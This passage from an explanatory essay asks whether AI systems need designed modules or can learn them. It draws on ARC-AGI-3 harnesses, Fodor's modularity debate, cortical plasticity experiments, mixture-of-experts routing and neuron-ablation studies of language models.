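The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best harness ideas to end up inside models if they are general enough, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. Researchers at Google first got models to reason this way by putting worked examples into the prompt, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do it without such examples. The pseudonymous forum writer momom2 used the same history in *momom2's Shortform* to criticise the ban on harnesses in the official scores, and predicted that ARC-AGI-3 would become fairly trivial once developers trained models to build their own harness as the first step of any task.

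The tools Astra made for itself are close to that prediction. Scores with minimal structure have also risen quickly. OpenAI's leading model scored 0.2 percent in April, 7.8 in July and 62.7 in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3. The harness changed somewhat over this period, since ARC Prize's standard version now lets the model choose notes to keep for the whole game. Still, recent models clearly do on their own much of what a harness designer would once have had to arrange, such as tracking objects, testing theories and planning ahead.

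The Foundation, however, describes two different kinds of move when it says that ideas have gone "behind the model API layer", the interface through which customers use a model. Both the trained network and the company's own software are behind that interface. Step-by-step reasoning went into the network's connection strengths. Preserved reasoning and compaction went mostly into the software, where customers no longer see the structure but engineers still decide what to keep between requests and when to summarise it.

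The evidence supports the Foundation's claim best for strategies, such as how to explore or when to write a simulation. A model can practise these in training and use them in any game. But training cannot supply in advance facts such as which tile opens the door in an unfamiliar game or how the kitchen robot's kitchen is laid out, so the system still needs somewhere to keep them. An independent check, such as the safety layer in a Waymo car, would also lose much of its value if it became part of the network whose mistakes it is supposed to catch.

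## Whether modules must be designed or can be learned

Engineers can put a memory or a safety check outside a trained network, but training may also produce separate working parts inside it. A mind could then be both modular and trained, and people who favor one approach over the other would have to explain where they still disagree. Psychologists and philosophers have similarly debated how much of the human mind is modular and whether experience can create new modules.

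### Fodor's modules and the modular mind

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of that argument in a 1983 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine features of modules. A module deals with a limited subject, starts automatically, works fast, gives fairly simple outputs and keeps its intermediate steps out of consciousness. It has a fixed place in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. Most importantly, it is encapsulated, meaning it can't use what the rest of the mind knows. A system counts as a module if it has most of these features.

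The Müller-Lyer illusion is the standard example of encapsulation. Two lines of the same length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other outwards. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal.

Fodor thought that perception and language are modular but that deciding what to believe is not, because anything a person knows might be relevant. McClelland's bridge player, for example, inferred a hidden danger from a spectator's failure to leave, a clue that a bridge module with access only to facts about cards would have missed. If Fodor is right, designers cannot build general reasoning out of encapsulated parts alone.

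Other theorists think the mind is modular throughout, a view known as massive modularity. Sperber (2001), in *In defense of massive modularity*, calls his own version an "extremist thesis", whereas Peter Carruthers, the view's most thorough defender, argues in *Moderately Massive Modularity* that the mind is massively but not wholly modular. These theorists avoid Fodor's objection by defining modules less strictly. Carruthers lets modules use some outside information, as long as they can't use all of it, and *Modularity in cognition* (2006) bases the concept on functional specialisation instead of encapsulation.

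Carruthers argues that evolution could improve a complex mind only if it could change one part without disturbing the others. He also argues that no brain could search everything it knows before each decision, so each part must work with limited information. Critics reply that many biological traits do not vary independently, and that a system can have access to all its knowledge without reading all of it, as people can use a library without reading every book. They add that a few general mechanisms with a large store of specialised programs might work as well as many specialised mechanisms. Soar is closer to that alternative because it applies one decision procedure to a large store of rules.

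### Specialised regions in the brain

Brain scans give clear evidence of specialisation. Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, scanned 20 people who watched short videos while doing unrelated listening tasks. With 14 minutes of scanning per person, they located 14 of the most widely studied regions, including ones for faces, places, written words, speech and thinking about other people's thoughts. They also found areas that respond to many kinds of demanding tasks. Each region is in roughly the same place in almost everyone.

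That regularity suggests inheritance, but the region for written words can't have evolved for reading, because writing is too recent. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* reports that the same area responds to faces in adults who can't read. In schoolchildren, areas that earlier responded to pictures of tools or limbs come to respond to words. So experience can produce a specialised region, apparently where the brain was already suited to analysing small combinations of visual features.

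### Rewired ferrets

The universal learning hypothesis predicts that cortex that normally serves one sense could learn to serve another. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) tested this in ferrets in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*. They surgically removed the normal inputs to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex, in newborn animals, and fibres from the eye grew into it. The auditory cortex then received visual signals as it developed.

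In normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to lines at a particular angle, and neurons with similar preferences lie together in a map. The rewired auditory cortex also developed such a map, with neurons as sharply tuned as those in visual cortex, but the map was less orderly. It had 1.1 points per square millimetre where neurons preferring all the different angles meet, compared with about 4.5 in visual cortex. The pattern of its long-range connections was somewhere between those of normal auditory and visual cortex.

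The animals could also use the rewired tissue to see. In a later experiment, ferrets responded to lights seen through the new pathway as lights rather than sounds, and they mostly lost this ability when researchers destroyed the rewired cortex. With the rewired cortex intact, they could tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal visual cortex.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but think people conclude too much from them. Auditory and visual cortex have a similar basic layout, so they may perform much the same operations on whatever input they receive. Nobody knows whether visual input would have the same effect on the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently. The experiment therefore shows that input can shape a region's organisation, but not that any piece of cortex can learn any function.

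### Reading Braille with visual cortex

When blind people read Braille, their visual cortex becomes active. In one study, disrupting this activity with magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled their reading errors. Makin and Krakauer object that the pulses' effects can spread to other areas. They also point out that most of the unusual activity occurs in higher visual areas, some of which also process touch and sound in sighted people.

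*Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* found that after sighted adults learned Braille, reading by touch activated their visual region for written words, and disrupting this region made their reading less accurate. The paper interprets this as large-scale reorganisation of a normal adult brain. Makin and Krakauer think instead that the brain began using an ability it already had. On either interpretation, the region processes written words whether they are read by sight or by touch.

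Children who gain sight through cataract surgery, some as old as 12, provide further evidence of a lasting structure. They can see something immediately, and some of the usual visual illusions fool them. Both findings would be surprising if other functions had taken over their visual cortex.

Language and arithmetic are harder for Makin and Krakauer to explain. In *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review evidence that visual cortex in people blind from birth responds more strongly when sentences are more grammatically complex and sums are more difficult. They doubt that strengthening existing inputs can explain this, but they don't claim that anyone has conclusively shown that visual cortex performs an entirely new computation.

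Experience therefore considerably influences what a brain region does, but inherited connections limit that influence. Brains always have these limits, so artificial networks are a better test of what experience would do without them, since their designers can leave out any division by subject.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Many large language models contain a division that engineers design and training fills. In an ordinary layer, every token passes through the same network. A mixture-of-experts layer has several networks side by side, typically 8 to 128, and each token goes through only a few of them. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe the steps, which look like this with four experts:

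1. The token arrives as x, a list of numbers that represents it in its context.
2. The router, a small trained component, multiplies x by a table of weights to get a score for each expert. Suppose that the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1.
3. The layer turns each score hᵢ into a probability, gᵢ = e^hᵢ / (e^h₁ + e^h₂ + e^h₃ + e^h₄). This gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.
4. It keeps the experts with the highest probabilities, in this case two. The others do no work on this token.
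5. The output is the weighted sum of the results, y = 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x).

Each such layer has its own router, which may send the next token to different experts. Engineers use this design mainly to save computation, because a model may use only 2 to 15 percent of its connection strengths for each token. They choose the number of experts but not what each one does. They also usually penalise uneven use, since the router might otherwise send nearly all tokens to a few experts and leave the rest untrained.

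### What the experts specialise in

Lasy and colleagues found that the experts in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b have some coherence, but are closer to a random assortment than to specialists in single subjects such as medicine or mathematics, as their name might suggest. They used a tool that separates a network's activity into recognisable features. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted these by meaning, using about 50 groups in all. An expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with the one group expected for a single subject and about 17 for random features.

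Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why unrelated features share an expert. Such features rarely occur together, so they can share one without interfering with each other. The penalty for uneven use also forces the router to spread a batch of similar texts over many experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found very specialized experts in late layers, which carry out small operations such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

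Specialisation is clearer among the neurons inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much each neuron contributed to the output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They compared the top 6.25 percent of neurons for different samples of text. Two samples from the same field shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, whereas samples from different fields shared 15 to 24 percent. Neurons that were important for just one field were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other fields. Training had therefore produced groups of neurons specialised by subject, but these groups did not match the experts the engineers had defined.

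Groups of experts that seem specialized may not be separate modules. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) disabled six groups in the model Command A+ that each seemed to serve a particular language or ability, and judged the results by criteria fixed in advance. Only the group for Arabic passed the strictest test, while three met a looser standard. The same method found separate groups in another model where earlier work had reported them, so it can detect modules when they exist.

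Designers can change how experts specialise with a fairly small constraint. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that routers that make one decision for a whole text typically group experts by topic, while routing each token separately gives finer specialisation. *EMO* (2026) routes tokens individually but requires all the tokens in a document to use the same pool of experts. Groups of experts then specialised by subject, although the model was given no subject labels. The full model performed as well as a standard one, and a small group of experts remained effective on its own. In this design, people choose to have experts divided by subject, but the divisions themselves are learned in training.

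### Removing parts of ordinary language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for modules in six language models with no built-in experts. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each of these four domains with a different network in the human brain.

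To find the neurons that mattered for a task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They ran the model on both and estimated each neuron's contribution as

contribution ≈ (activity on one problem − activity on the other) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

A neuron scores highly if its activity differs between the problems and the difference affects the answer. The highest-scoring 0.1 percent of neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9 percent on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains.

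This formula is an approximation, so Han and colleagues also tested removal directly. They took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on a different task, replacing those neurons' activity with what it would have been on the other version of the problem. If the neurons form a module, this should mostly impair performance on tasks within their domain.

| Neurons disrupted | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the domain (%) | Fall in other domains (%) |
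|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Across all pairs of tasks, performance fell by an average of 25.9 percent within a domain and 2.5 percent outside it. Formal reasoning accounted for 20 of the 46 tasks and had the largest effect, which raises the within-domain average. Disrupting the language neurons caused models to make grammatical errors, but they mostly still reasoned correctly. When the physical reasoning neurons were disrupted, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

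The neurons might look specialised because different subjects use different words, even if the model did no separate reasoning. The results from GPT-2 help to rule this out. GPT-2 can represent the meanings of words about people and objects, but it does no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Only models that could do the tasks separated the kinds of reasoning.

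Han and colleagues think the divisions form because they prevent interference. If the same neurons handled grammar and arithmetic, learning more about one could worsen performance on the other. The brain may also save energy by using only a few neurons for each task, but training doesn't reward language models for saving energy, so saving energy can't be necessary for modules to form. The experiment did not directly test whether preventing interference is the reason.

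It also measured specialisation better than separation. The neurons for different domains lie in many of the same layers, and the tests don't show how much information passes between them. These groups of neurons might count as modules under a definition based on function, but there is no evidence that they are encapsulated in Fodor's sense.

The number of modules researchers find also depends partly on how they look for them. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the neurons of a small Qwen model into 10 groups and found one for programming. With 20 groups, programming split into several, including one for analysing and debugging code. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of neurons that stay highly active across many different tasks, perhaps a little like the brain areas that respond to any demanding task.

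### When researchers know the right division

Nobody knows the ideal set of modules for a language model, so researchers have also used artificial tasks where the ideal set is known. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 small networks on data that followed between 2 and 32 rules. In their simplest example, the input is the numbers 1 and 2 with a label for either addition or multiplication, and the right answer is 3 for addition and 2 for multiplication. An ideal modular network would use one module for each rule.

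| System | What chooses the module |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since there is only one network |
| Modular | Training, using the numbers and the label |
| Modular, label only | Training, using only the label |
| Perfectly specialised | The researchers, who assign one module to each rule |

The perfectly specialised system learned faster and performed best in most of the comparisons, with its largest advantage when there were many rules. The ordinary modular system usually beat the monolithic one, but often only slightly, and with few rules the monolithic system sometimes did better. Giving the router only the label helped somewhat, but the system still did not learn the right division.

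A common failure was collapse, in which one module does nothing and another has to learn two rules. Mittal and colleagues measure it partly by

collapse = 1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used module)

where R is the number of modules. With four modules, the result is 0 if each does a quarter of the work, 0.8 if the least-used one does 5 percent, and 1 if it does nothing. Collapse grew worse with more rules, which is also when good specialisation would have helped most. These networks were far smaller than language models and had a much narrower range of data, so they don't show that broad training would fail in the same way. They do show that a useful division can exist without training finding it.

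### Combining known parts in new ways

Neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, use a different arrangement of modules for each question. To answer "What colour is the bird?" about a photograph, one small network finds the bird and another names its colour. A parser determines the arrangement from the question, while the modules learn their tasks from examples of correct answers. The same modules can then answer questions about other objects. The following year, Ronghang Hu and colleagues trained a network to choose the arrangement as well, starting from arrangements designed by experts.

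In 2019 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues tested whether this helps with unfamiliar combinations. Their networks answered questions about pictures of letters and digits, such as whether there was an A to the left of a B. In the hardest version, each character that came first in a question was paired with only one other character during training, and the test used new pairs. A network with one module for each character and a third to compare them answered almost every question correctly. A network with its modules in a chain did badly, as did general-purpose networks, although the general-purpose networks improved as training included more pairs. When a network had to learn the arrangement of its modules during training, it often learned one that did not generalise.

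Varied training can teach a network without designed modules to recombine what it knows. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard transformer on 100,000 small sets of made-up instructions, with word meanings that changed from set to set. Given a few examples from a new set, the transformer interpreted new combinations correctly about 80 percent of the time, much like the people they tested. It still failed on tests that required longer answers than it had practised.

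The choice of comparison also affects how much modules seem to help. *THEIA* (2026) compared a hand-designed network of four modules with less modular networks on long chains of logical steps. One transformer failed to train with the shared settings, but another, which the researchers had tuned, could handle longer chains. Comparing the modular network with only the first transformer would have overstated the need for designed modules.

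### Whether modules reduce the need for data

In theory, a modular system should need fewer training examples. Suppose a robot has to choose one of ten objects, one of ten places to put it and one of ten speeds. If it learns every combination separately, it may need examples of all 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. With a separate module for each choice, ten well-chosen examples could cover all the options. But this works only if the choices are independent. If fragile objects need a lower speed, the modules must exchange information, and the robot can't learn the task properly if its designer has kept them apart.

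*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) finds a statistical advantage for models that combine pre-trained experts. The result concerns how well the gate, which sets each expert's weight, generalises from a limited sample. It excludes the data needed to train the experts, and it assumes that every expert assigns a nonzero probability to everything in the data. The result is therefore stronger evidence for reusing trained parts than for building a whole mind from modules.

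Modules that might reduce the amount of training data a network needs do not have to be designed by hand either. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) found that regularisation based on the kind of noise in real neurons led networks to develop modular connections. These connections made the networks more robust and better at combining what they had learned. Mittal and colleagues gave their networks unlimited fresh data, so their experiment did not test whether modules reduce the amount needed. Nobody has yet shown that modules let a general-purpose language model learn from roughly as few words as a child hears.

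### Who chooses the divisions

Broad training can produce specialised parts, so the need for modules isn't enough to justify designing an architecture. But the parts that Han and colleagues found specialise by subject, such as language or social reasoning, while Soar and the Common Model of Cognition are divided mainly by process, such as memory or perception. The results therefore don't show that training produces the kind of architecture these designers had in mind. Researchers could look for that architecture with similar removal tests, for example by checking whether they can disrupt a model's ability to keep track of a new fact without affecting what it learned in training.

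Training may fail to produce a useful division into modules for different reasons. In Mittal and colleagues' experiment, the right division would have improved the results, but the networks learned a worse one. More varied data, a better training method or a constraint such as EMO's might solve that problem. In other cases, training doesn't reward the division. Training a model to predict the next word, for example, doesn't reward it for remembering a customer for months. In those cases, a developer has to change the training or add the module directly.

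Designers can also choose bad divisions, such as the chain of modules in Bahdanau and colleagues' experiment. A capable model can make some divisions itself while it works, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote separate programs for different parts of a game. The remaining disagreement is about which divisions are worth fixing in advance. The best candidates are those that help with many unrelated tasks and that models keep failing to learn even as their training data become broader.
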